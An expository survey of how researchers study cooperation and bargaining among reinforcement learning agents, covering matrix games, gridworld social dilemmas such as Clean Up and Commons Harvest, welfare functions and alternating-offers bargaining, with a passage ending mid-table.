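# Experimental methods for studying bargaining and cooperation among reinforcement learning agents

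## What these experiments are and the ideas they rest on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When several such agents share an environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and their interests may agree in some respects and conflict in others. In experiments on this mixed case, researchers put learning agents into a game, let them train, and then measure whether they cooperate, how they divide the gains and how they fare with unfamiliar partners.

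Gathering, a simple example from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), puts two agents on a two-dimensional grid where apples grow. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Both agents learned with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. After 40 million training steps, the researchers counted how often the agents fired, relative to the time when both were in play. The agents fired a lot where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful and hits had little effect. These differences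 appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

### Policies, games and equilibria

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. In Gathering, the agent observes the patch of grid around and ahead of it, and the policy picks one of eight actions, such as stepping, turning or firing. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in an episode. Most studies discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so an apple collected 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one collected now.

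Researchers usually describe the set-up mathematically as a *Markov game*. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function giving the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each player. Often a player sees only part of the state. If all the reward functions are identical, the players form a team. If the rewards always sum to zero, one player's gain is another's loss. Most games in the literature on bargaining and cooperation lie between these extremes and are called *mixed-motive games*. A matrix game, in which each player makes one choice and a table gives the payoffs, is a Markov game with a single state.

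The best-known matrix game is the prisoner's dilemma. In one common version, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the highest possible return given what the co-players do. Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (4 beats 3) and defection (1 beats 0). In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing policy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation gives both players more.

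Much of this vocabulary has an equivalent in reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that computing a best response is the same operation as "greedy policy improvement", the step by which a single agent improves its policy. The equivalence breaks down during training, though, because a learner that treats its co-players as part of the environment models that environment accurately only while their policies stay fixed. Once they learn too, each improvement by one agent changes the data that reach the others, a difficulty researchers call non-stationarity. For instance, Q-learning is proven to converge to the best policy in a small, fixed environment under certain conditions, but the proof does not cover two Q-learners facing each other. An agent that improves its own return while treating the others as fixed is a *naive learner*.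 Leibo and colleagues deliberately used naive learners to model players with limited foresight.

### Coordination, dilemmas and bargaining

Agents can fail to cooperate for different reasons, and it matters which one an experiment contains. The mildest case is *pure coordination*, in which two players each earn 1 if they pick the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. The game has two efficient equilibria and the players are indifferent between them, so the only difficulty is arriving at the same one.

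A *social dilemma* has one recognisable cooperative outcome and a motive to defect from it. Leibo and colleagues define it with four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). The motive to defect can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, has only greed, and Stag Hunt, where the danger is cooperating alone, has only fear.

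In a game of many steps, no single action amounts to cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues sorted whole policies into cooperators and defectors, for example by how readily they fired the beam. They then matched the groups against each other and checked whether the average returns satisfied the same inequalities. A game that passes is a *sequential social dilemma*. Most of the Gathering settings that passed had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The procedure depends on where the researcher draws the line between the groups, since aggressiveness comes in degrees and some policies fit neither group.

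A *bargaining problem* has several efficient equilibria, and the players prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people would rather attend a concert together than apart but disagree about the composer. Anyone who goes alone gets nothing. If the payoffs are (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, a coin toss that both can see gives each player 2.5 on average, and neither has an obvious reason to object. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the game is no longer symmetric and there is no obvious compromise.

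In this second version, no player is tempted to cheat, because leaving the agreed concert earns zero. Cooperation can still fail if each player holds out for a different outcome that it could defend as fair. Stastny and colleagues give this explanation for why cooperation broke down between their independently trained agents. A remedy for social dilemmas may therefore do nothing for bargaining. Threatening to punish defectors is useless if there are none, and harmful if an agent mistakes a partner with a different idea of fairness for a cheat. Some games contain both problems, including Stastny and colleagues' variant of the Coin Game, a small grid world with coloured coins. Researchers using such a game have to separate the two kinds of failure before they can credit a method with fixing either.

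### Four ways to score an agreement

The *disagreement point* is what the players get if they fail to agree. Sometimes the game's rules set it. In a bargaining game from *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to split a pool of items, and both receive zero if ten turns pass without a deal. In other games the researcher has to choose it, as Stastny and colleagues did for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by using the payoffs of joint defection.

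A *welfare function* turns a set of payoffs into a single score, so that one can say which agreement is better overall. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two players' returns and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. Four functions come up again and again:

- The *utilitarian* function is the sum, V₁ + V₂.
- The *egalitarian* function is the smaller of the two gains, V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂.
- The *Nash* function is the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂).
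- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule looks for the efficient outcome at which the ratio of the gains equals the ratio of the largest gains each player could have hoped for. In practice one computes the gap between the two ratios and drives it to zero.

The asymmetric concert game shows how much they differ. The disagreement point is (0, 0), the two agreements are (4, 1) and (2, 2), and a fair coin toss between them gives an average payoff of (3, 1.5). The largest possible gains are 4 for the first player and 2 for the second, a ratio of 2.

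| Welfare function | At (4, 1) | At (2, 2) | Coin toss, (3, 1.5) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian (smaller gain) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | (2, 2) |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | coin toss |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (gap, lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 0 | coin toss |

A fair coin is the best weighting for the last two rows. If the coin lands on (4, 1) with probability p, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = ½, and their ratio is 2 there. Each player then gets three quarters of its best possible gain. This assumes that the players share a coin, which they can approximate in a repeated game by taking turns.

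The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide here only because of the particular numbers used. If we replace (2, 2) with (2, 3), the Nash product is highest at (2.5, 2.5), while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives roughly (2.86, 2.14). The two solutions rest on different axioms. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the Nash solution is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, treats the players symmetrically, does not depend on the units of each player's payoff, and does not change when an option nobody would have chosen is removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last of these with a monotonicity requirement, roughly that better opportunities should not hurt a player.

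In these experiments a designer chooses the reward numbers, and their units can affect which agreement looks best. Doubling the second player's payoffs makes the agreements (4, 2) and (2, 4) without changing anything about the concerts. The two agreements now have the same sum, and the smaller of the two players' gains is now largest under the coin toss. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices stay the same. Adding up rewards across agents therefore assumes that a point means the same to each of them.

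The disagreement point matters just as much. Suppose the first player could earn 2 by walking away and the rest of the table stayed the same. The Nash product would then be highest at (4, 1), because a good fallback strengthens a player's bargaining position. The sum does not depend on fallbacks, and Baumann notes that maximizing it can therefore select a deal that leaves someone worse off than no deal.

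Welfare functions that are impartial, meaning indifferent to which player is which, can rule out some unreasonable demands. Stastny and colleagues compare the outcomes (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial function would favour (1, 11), because swapping the players gives (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than that for both players. However, welfare functions cannot settle a dispute between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

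### From Axelrod's tournaments to deep learning

The method grew out of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every program played every other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, did best. Later work, as Baumann recounts, found that other strategies can compete with tit-for-tat, and that more forgiving versions can beat it because one defection does not set off a long run of retaliation.

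Axelrod's programs followed fixed rules. In 1996 Sandholm and Crites published a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma played by Q-learners, which had to learn their behaviour by trial and error. Deep-learning studies began in earnest in 2017 with Gathering and with Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat, built from trained networks. A year later Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a learning rule that accounts for how an agent's behaviour will change what its co-player learns next. Methods like this are called *opponent shaping*.

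Researchers still use round-robin tournaments, now to compare learning rules. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports one with nine entrants playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's own rule, DUOS, came first with a mean score of 2.18. It scored 3.96 against a naive learner and 1.28 against a rival called POLA-OM, so its mean would have been lower in a field with fewer naive learners and more POLA-OMs. In further tournaments it ranked between second and fifth. Axelrod's winner had the same weakness, because a strategy's rank in a tournament depends on the other entrants.

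### Why researchers simulate at all

Game theory often predicts too many outcomes to replace training the agents and seeing what they do. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) summarises the folk theorem in the form that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. The theorem concerns games that repeat forever between sufficiently patient players. Under a technical condition, such players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them, because credible punishment deters deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 1 point per round. Permanent cooperation, at (3, 3), gives both players more. So does an arrangement in which they cooperate in half the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest, for an average of (3.5, 1.5). The theorem gives no reason to expect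 either arrangement over the other.

Which equilibrium the players reach then depends on how they learn. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes the understanding of this dependence as limited, but theorists can now work it out in some cases. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse players who hold beliefs about each other's policies and play a near-best response to them. Each player occasionally tests its beliefs against what it has seen and draws new ones if they fail. A player may also replace beliefs that pass, as a form of exploration, but it does so less often the better it is doing. The worst-off player is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. Wang and Wu prove that, as exploration and testing errors become rare, the players are almost always at approximate equilibria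 in which the lowest payoff is as high as possible.

In the concert game, this criterion selects (2, 2), the egalitarian outcome, although neither player has fairness as a goal. If the designer makes the first player's exploration rate respond to only a quarter of its payoff, that player explores more at (2, 2), and the same criterion selects (4, 1). The choice of learning rule can thus favor some divisions of payoffs over others, as a welfare function would, even if nobody has specified one. The selected outcome can also be bad for people outside the game. Wang and Wu show that, under suitable conditions, the same dynamics lead to collusion among firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, with every firm earning more than it would under ordinary competition.

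Players in classical game-theoretic models know the rules of the game and compute their responses exactly. Deep reinforcement learners do neither, so there is little alternative to running experiments to see how they behave. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering, in which agents pick apples and can fire a beam at rivals, with Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more for catching their prey together. Both games can yield the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference the payoff tables don't explain. The researchers attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn whichever behavior is harder. In Gathering, aiming the beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone.

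### The parts of an experiment

An experiment of this kind has four parts: a game, a learner, test partners and measures. In Gathering, the game was the apple grid, with regrowth and removal times that the researchers varied, and the learner was the deep Q-network. When they recorded firing rates, each agent played with the partner it had trained with. For the payoff tables, they drew policies from separate groups, some trained with plentiful apples and some with scarce ones, and had them play each other. The measures were the firing rate and the return. The firing rate shows how aggressive the agents became, but two pairs that never fire can still divide the apples very differently, and detecting that difference requires a measure based on the returns.

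## Games that test whether agents cooperate

### Matrix games

The simplest tests of cooperation are matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues give them these payoffs, where R again stands for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
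| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

Suppose a player expects its co-player to cooperate with probability p. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 3p + 1, so defecting is one point better whatever p is. In Chicken, cooperating earns 2p + 1 and defecting earns 4p, so defecting is better only if the co-player will probably cooperate (p > ½). In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4p and defecting earns 2p + 1, so cooperating is better only if p > ½.

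A learner that defects in the prisoner's dilemma could have either motive, and the other two games help distinguish the two. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, so if agents end up at (1, 1) instead of (4, 4), the cause is the risk of cooperating alone. Chicken removes that fear, but its equilibria include (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the agents are in conflict over who gives way, which makes the game partly a bargaining problem.

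Researchers usually have agents play these games many times in a row and let them see the previous moves, which changes the incentives. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating earns a discounted reward of 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 4 + γ/(1 − γ), since the first defection earns 4 and every later round earns 1. Cooperating is better than always defecting, or alternating between the two moves, when γ exceeds ⅓. The repeated game takes little compute and is easy to analyse, but cooperation is already one of the actions the agent can choose. In a gridworld, the agent has to learn a sequence of actions that amounts to cooperating.

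### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, is about the smallest step from a matrix game to a grid game. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe its rules in *SocialJax*, a software collection of social dilemmas. Two players share a room in which coins appear, and each coin is equally likely to be either player's colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

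The dilemma follows from a short calculation. Assume that somebody picks up every coin, and that when both players want the same coin, each gets there first half the time. The average payoffs per coin are then:

- *Both cooperate.* Each player collects its own half of the coins and earns 0.5.
- *Both defect.* Each player picks up half of all coins, which earns 0.5. The co-player takes the other half, and half of those are the player's own, so the player loses 2 on a quarter of all coins. The result is 0.
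- *One defects.* The defector collects all its own coins and half of the cooperator's, for 0.75. The cooperator is left with a quarter of the coins and loses 2 on another quarter, for −0.25.

Over two coins, the last case gives the defector 1.5 points and the cooperator −0.5, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1. The payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains a player 0.25 points per coin whatever the co-player does. Changing the penalty does not affect this gain, because only the player whose coin is taken loses points. With no penalty, the two players' scores would total 1 point per coin under every pair of policies, and there would be no dilemma.

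Independent learners do poorly even in the Coin Game, which Guo, Shi and colleagues rate as easy, partly because its actions have few long-term effects. For example, an agent loses points as soon as the other takes its coin. They report a mean return of 39 when each agent learned from its own reward and 164 when both learned from a shared one.

### Restraint and contribution

In larger gridworlds, more time passes between an action and its consequences. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built two such games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Harvest is a *commons dilemma*, in which each individual gains by depleting a shared resource. Cleanup is a *public goods dilemma*, in which each individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide a shared resource. Researchers still use both, often under the names Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

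Commons Harvest tests whether agents show restraint. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In the SocialJax version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with at least three apples within two cells, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average waits for the first three cases are therefore 40, 200 and 1,000 steps respectively, and episodes in this kind of game usually last 1,000 steps. An agent that eats one of the last three apples around an empty cell gains a point but makes the average wait for that cell to refill five times as long for everyone. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, no more apples grow there.

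Clean Up tests whether agents will contribute to a public good. Apples grow in an orchard, but only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. The chance of regrowth is α(θ_d − f)/(θ_d − θ_r), kept between 0 and α, where f is the polluted share of the river. Growth stops at the pollution level θ_d and reaches its maximum rate α at the lower level θ_r. In SocialJax, the river stays clean for 50 steps, after which another tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 at each step, so agents must keep cleaning to keep apples growing. Agents get no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while they do it.

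Papers sometimes use the same name for different versions of a game. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) counts apples within three cells instead of two and lets agents give up 1 point to take 50 from another agent as punishment. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) deducts 1 point for each shot of the cleaning beam and uses ten agents instead of the seven in SocialJax. Returns from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

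### Why delayed benefits are hard to learn from

In both games the selfish action rewards the agent immediately, while the damage to the group builds up later. Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose seven agents share the orchard equally and one gives up an apple to clean the river. With γ = 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and the cleaner gets only a seventh of the extra apples. Its cleaning would have to produce about 19 extra apples 100 steps later for it to break even.

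The agent also has to discover that cleaning leads to apples. It takes a hundred other actions between cleaning and getting an apple, and its co-players take hundreds more, any of which could have caused the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Clean Up adds a threshold, since cleaning produces no apples until pollution drops far enough. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that this took at least three cooperating agents, so an agent that tries cleaning on its own gets no sign that it helps. Agents trained on individual reward ended with a mean return of zero.

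Delay alone does not stop an agent from learning restraint, though. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) first trained a single agent on a small map of the commons game. It learned to harvest sustainably because any apple it left was still there later. With several agents, a co-player can eat that apple, and most of the reward for restraint goes to other agents.

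### What the first studies found

Leibo and colleagues found in 2017 that incentives shaped behaviour in their hunting game, Wolfpack, much as they did in Gathering. When one wolf touches the prey, the two wolves share a larger reward if the other is close enough. When the researchers increased either this reward or the distance that counted as close, more wolves were present at each capture. In Gathering, when learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

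Perolat and colleagues followed a larger group of deep Q-learners through training in the commons game, where agents could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. The agents acted randomly at first. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for places with more apples and to stop using the beam, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they harvested so efficiently that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted randomly. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

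During this recovery the agents mainly learned to shoot each other, although their total reward makes it look as if they cooperated. The shooting kept some of them out of play at any moment, so fewer were harvesting and the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. In another run, only one agent in twelve had the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, earning more than they did from a smaller area. Returns were more unequal on maps whose walls made it easier to keep others out. A high group return in Commons Harvest can thus come from restraint, conflict or something like private property, and a researcher has to look at the agents' behaviour to know which.

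In 2018 Hughes and colleagues used Cleanup to test a reward penalty for earning more than other agents. Groups with this penalty cleaned more, collected more apples and shared them more equally than groups of standard learners. A penalty for earning less than others did not increase cooperation in that game.

### The formal conditions and the Schelling diagram

Whether a gridworld contains a social dilemma is not obvious from its rules. For two players, Leibo and colleagues check this by sorting policies into cooperators and defectors and comparing the returns when the two groups meet. Guo, Shi and colleagues give a version for N players. Let C(x) be the average return of a cooperator, and D(x) that of a defector, when x of its N − 1 co-players cooperate. The conditions are:

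1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so universal cooperation is better than universal defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(x) > C(x) for small x (*fear*), for large x (*greed*), or for both.

A *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C and D against x. If the defectors' line (D) is higher at the left end, where few co-players cooperate, the game has fear. If it is higher at the right end, where many cooperate, the game has greed. In the Coin Game calculation, each line has two points. C rises from −0.25 to 0.5 and D rises from 0 to 0.75, so D is higher at both ends and the game has both fear and greed.

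For most games nobody can work out the lines by hand, so Guo, Shi and colleagues estimated them from simulations. They trained cooperators on a common reward, where every agent receives the group's reward, and defectors on individual reward. They mixed the two in different proportions, ran 30 episodes and averaged the returns. In the open version of Commons Harvest they found fear, because a single defector eats the last apple of patch after patch and ruins the harvest for the rest. When the map divides the apples between two rooms, one defector is not enough to do severe damage. In Clean Up they found greed, because once enough agents clean the river, another agent earns more by staying in the orchard.

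### What the check misses

The lines on a Schelling diagram depend as much on the policies the researcher chose as on the game. With ideal policies, the Coin Game has both greed and fear. With trained agents, Guo, Shi and colleagues found fear but no greed, because an agent facing a cooperator did better by cooperating too. They also matched five of their games to classical matrix games by their rules, but the diagrams agree with only one match. For example, Mushrooms, in which some mushrooms feed only the other players, should resemble Chicken, a game of greed, but its diagram shows fear. Coop Mining, in which valuable ore takes several miners, should resemble Stag Hunt, a game of fear, but its diagram shows mainly greed.

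One possible reason is that the two groups of agents differ in skill as well as in willingness to cooperate. An agent trained on individual reward may be worse at collecting coins. An agent trained on common reward is also not necessarily a good cooperator. In Clean Up, such agents had a mean return of 970, while agents that kept part of their own reward and shared the rest reached up to 1,780, perhaps because they could tell more easily which of their actions had led to reward. The diagram would probably look different with those agents as the cooperators. Repeating the check with several kinds of cooperator and defector would show whether a finding of fear or greed depends on which agents are used.

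Sorting policies by behaviour, as Leibo and colleagues do, can label agents cooperative even when they lower the group's return. In Commons Harvest, Guo, Shi and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of apples left on the map. Some agents trained to value only others' rewards left so many that the group's return fell, and the most extreme ate none. A threshold on this measure would class these agents as cooperators.

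Both versions of the check also reduce each player to a fixed choice between two types. The diagram can't show a policy like tit-for-tat, which cooperates or defects depending on the co-player, even though such policies can make cooperation stable. The inequalities ignore the size of the payoffs, so two games that pass the check may not be equally hard for a learner. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested a method in which agents learn to reward each other for cooperating. It produced high cooperation in one prisoner's dilemma but failed when the researchers rescaled the payoffs, even though the conditions for greed and fear still held.

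Finally, an experiment may contain no dilemma even when its game passes the test. Gallego has a language model write a single program that controls all ten agents in Clean Up, and selects programs by the welfare of the group. The agents can divide the work by their identity numbers, for example by taking turns at the river. No agent has an interest of its own, so, as Gallego points out, a good result means the program has solved a scheduling problem and is little evidence that self-interested agents would cooperate.

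### Hiding the rules

An agent that trains for millions of steps on one map can memorize that map's solution. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) varies the map and hides part of the mechanics. Each episode draws a new configuration and keeps it for five trials of up to 400 steps, so that agents can use what they learned in earlier trials in later ones.

In OpenCleanup, a version of Clean Up, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and dark waste needs several treatments. Agents make cleaning tools by picking up two of four basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and their effects change between episodes, which gives 16!/9!, or about 58 million, possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness, and hidden rules determine how much each kind is worth and how fast it grows back. There are 6¹⁰,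 or about 60 million, possible sets of these rules.

Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight large language models, mostly in teams of five copies of the same model, with three configurations per game. At every step, each model received a text description of its surroundings, and it kept a short list of its own notes from one trial to the next. The researchers did not train any reinforcement learning agents, and they describe training agents that can adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge.

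The models discovered many of the rules of OpenCleanup, and almost all of them did better in the second trial than in the first. In most teams, however, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. This could reflect either specialisation or free-riding, so the researchers also measured total cleaning. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate, which fits specialisation, while four other teams appeared to free-ride, since both their total cleaning and their returns declined.

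Every team in OpenHarvest eventually ate its last apple, even though each agent had been told in its instructions that a patch eaten bare would never recover. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive the longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for the next best model. Even so, its orchards died sooner after the second trial, and from then on its agents mostly concluded in their notes that holding back was pointless because others would take the apples.

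The researchers then had five different models play together in each game. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, which kept apples growing but greatly lowered its own score, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, it stopped limiting its harvest and wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others". This difference is consistent with the structure of the games, since one agent's cleaning adds to the public good even if nobody joins in, whereas four agents can eat whatever a fifth one leaves. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three configurations per game.

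For their Schelling diagrams, Guo, Fang and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and told some copies to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. OpenCleanup again showed greed without fear. A lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of defectors, because there is nothing to eat unless someone cleans. OpenHarvest showed both fear and greed, while the trained agents in SocialJax's open version of Commons Harvest had shown only fear. The difference could have come from the new rules or from the switch from trained cooperators to instructed ones. Separating these explanations would require running both kinds of agent in the same game.

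## Games in which agents must agree on terms

Commons Harvest and Clean Up test whether agents cooperate at all, while bargaining games test whether they can agree on one of several ways to cooperate. A researcher designing a bargaining experiment must decide what the agents divide, who may propose a division, how many rounds they have, what each agent keeps private, how much delay reduces their payoffs and what they receive if they never agree. The rules about proposals and rounds are called the *protocol*. Changing any of these choices can change the agreed split, even if the goods stay the same.

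### From one offer to many

The *ultimatum game* has the shortest protocol. One player proposes how to divide a pie worth 1, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get zero. A responder that cares only about its own return should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should keep nearly everything. If the responder may make one counter-offer, it gains the advantage because it makes the last offer.

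In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a version with no last offer. The players take turns proposing until one accepts, and each rejection multiplies the size of the pie by a discount factor d. Let x be the share a proposer can keep. A responder that rejects becomes the next proposer and can keep a share x of a pie of size d, which is worth dx. It therefore accepts any offer of at least dx, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. So x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). At d = 0.9, the players agree immediately, and the first proposer gets about 0.526 of the pie, leaving 0.474 for the other.

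If the players have different discount factors, the same reasoning gives the first proposer (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the pie. A proposer with a factor of 0.9 gets 0.714 against a responder with a factor of 0.8, so the responder loses much more from being impatient than from moving second. Players with equal factors close to 1 split the pie almost equally. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, cite the more general result that the equilibrium of an alternating-offers game approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

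Most experiments have a final round, which changes the prediction. The last proposer can take everything, so a proposer with n rounds left keeps xₙ = 1 − d·xₙ₋₁, starting from x₁ = 1. At d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1 in a one-round game, 0.10 with two rounds, 0.91 with three and 0.18 with four. Even with 20 rounds the prediction is 0.46, compared with 0.53 from 1/(1 + d), so that formula is the wrong benchmark for a game with a short deadline. If training also multiplies later rewards by γ per round, the agent behaves as if the pie shrank by a factor of dγ each round.

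### Learned play and the predictions

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), agents took turns proposing how to split a pool of items. The game originally had a fixed limit of ten turns, no penalty for delay and no reward without a deal. These rules unintentionally recreated the logic of the ultimatum game, because the agent that moved first could wait until turn nine and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing. The researchers removed this advantage by setting a random limit of between 4 and 10 turns for each game.

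*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) compared agents' behavior in alternating-offers bargaining with game theory more directly. Two agents divided a single pie with a discount factor of 0.9 and a deadline of 20 rounds, and could offer their partner either 0.5 or 0.1 of it. Chang expected perfectly rational agents to agree on the low offer immediately. Instead, the second player learned to reject the first player's offer, and the second player's reward rose while the first player's fell.

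Refusing a low offer can be rational in this game, although Chang explains this kind of refusal as a *non-credible threat*, one that a rational player would not carry out because it would lose by doing so. The second player gets 0.1 if it accepts the low offer. If it refuses and then gets the first player to accept a low offer, it receives 0.9 of a pie of size 0.9, or 0.81. Working backwards from the deadline shows that a responder should refuse whenever an even number of rounds remains. The restriction to two possible offers causes the delay, because the first player would have to offer more than half to get an immediate deal but cannot. The restriction also prevents a test of Rubinstein's predicted share of 0.526, since neither player can propose it.

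In a second version, Chang's agents divided three issues at once and could split each in any proportion. One agent valued the issues at 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 3, 2 and 1. If each takes its favourite and they split the middle one equally, both get 4, which is the Nash solution. Early in training, the responding agent accepted every offer. After about 1,600 epochs it began to let the talks fail, which gave each agent a penalty of 1, and the proposer then offered more. This fits the idea of a non-credible threat better, but it could also have been temporary exploration. An experimenter could find out by freezing the responder's policy and checking whether it still refuses low offers that it would gain by accepting.

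Theory gives the exact best time to accept an offer when the opponent is a program that concedes on a fixed schedule. If the program offers (t/T)^(1/c) of the pie in round t of T, where c sets how quickly it concedes, and d is the discount factor per round, then accepting in round t is worth (t/T)^(1/c) × dᵗ. This value is highest at t = −1/(c ln d), provided that this comes before the deadline. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the best time is between rounds 9 and 10. Chang's agents generally accepted a little earlier than the best time, which is understandable given the penalty for missing the deadline. They could evidently optimise against a fixed opponent, but little can be inferred from this about what two learners will agree on.

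### Deal or No Deal

Many researchers use a game called Deal or No Deal, in which the players value the goods differently and don't know each other's values. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) describe the rules in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. The pool contains 5 to 7 items of three kinds: books, hats and basketballs. Each player has a private value for each kind, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. Every kind is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both. The players take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total, and both get zero if they reach no deal.

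Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values a book at 4, a hat at 0 and a ball at 2, while player B values them at 1, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to divide the items, and five of them are Pareto-optimal. All five give both hats to B:

| A receives | Value to A and B | Sum | Product | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and three balls | (10, 6) | 16 | 60 | 6 |
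| Book and two balls | (8, 7) | 15 | 56 | 7 |
| Book and one ball | (6, 8) | 14 | 48 | 6 |
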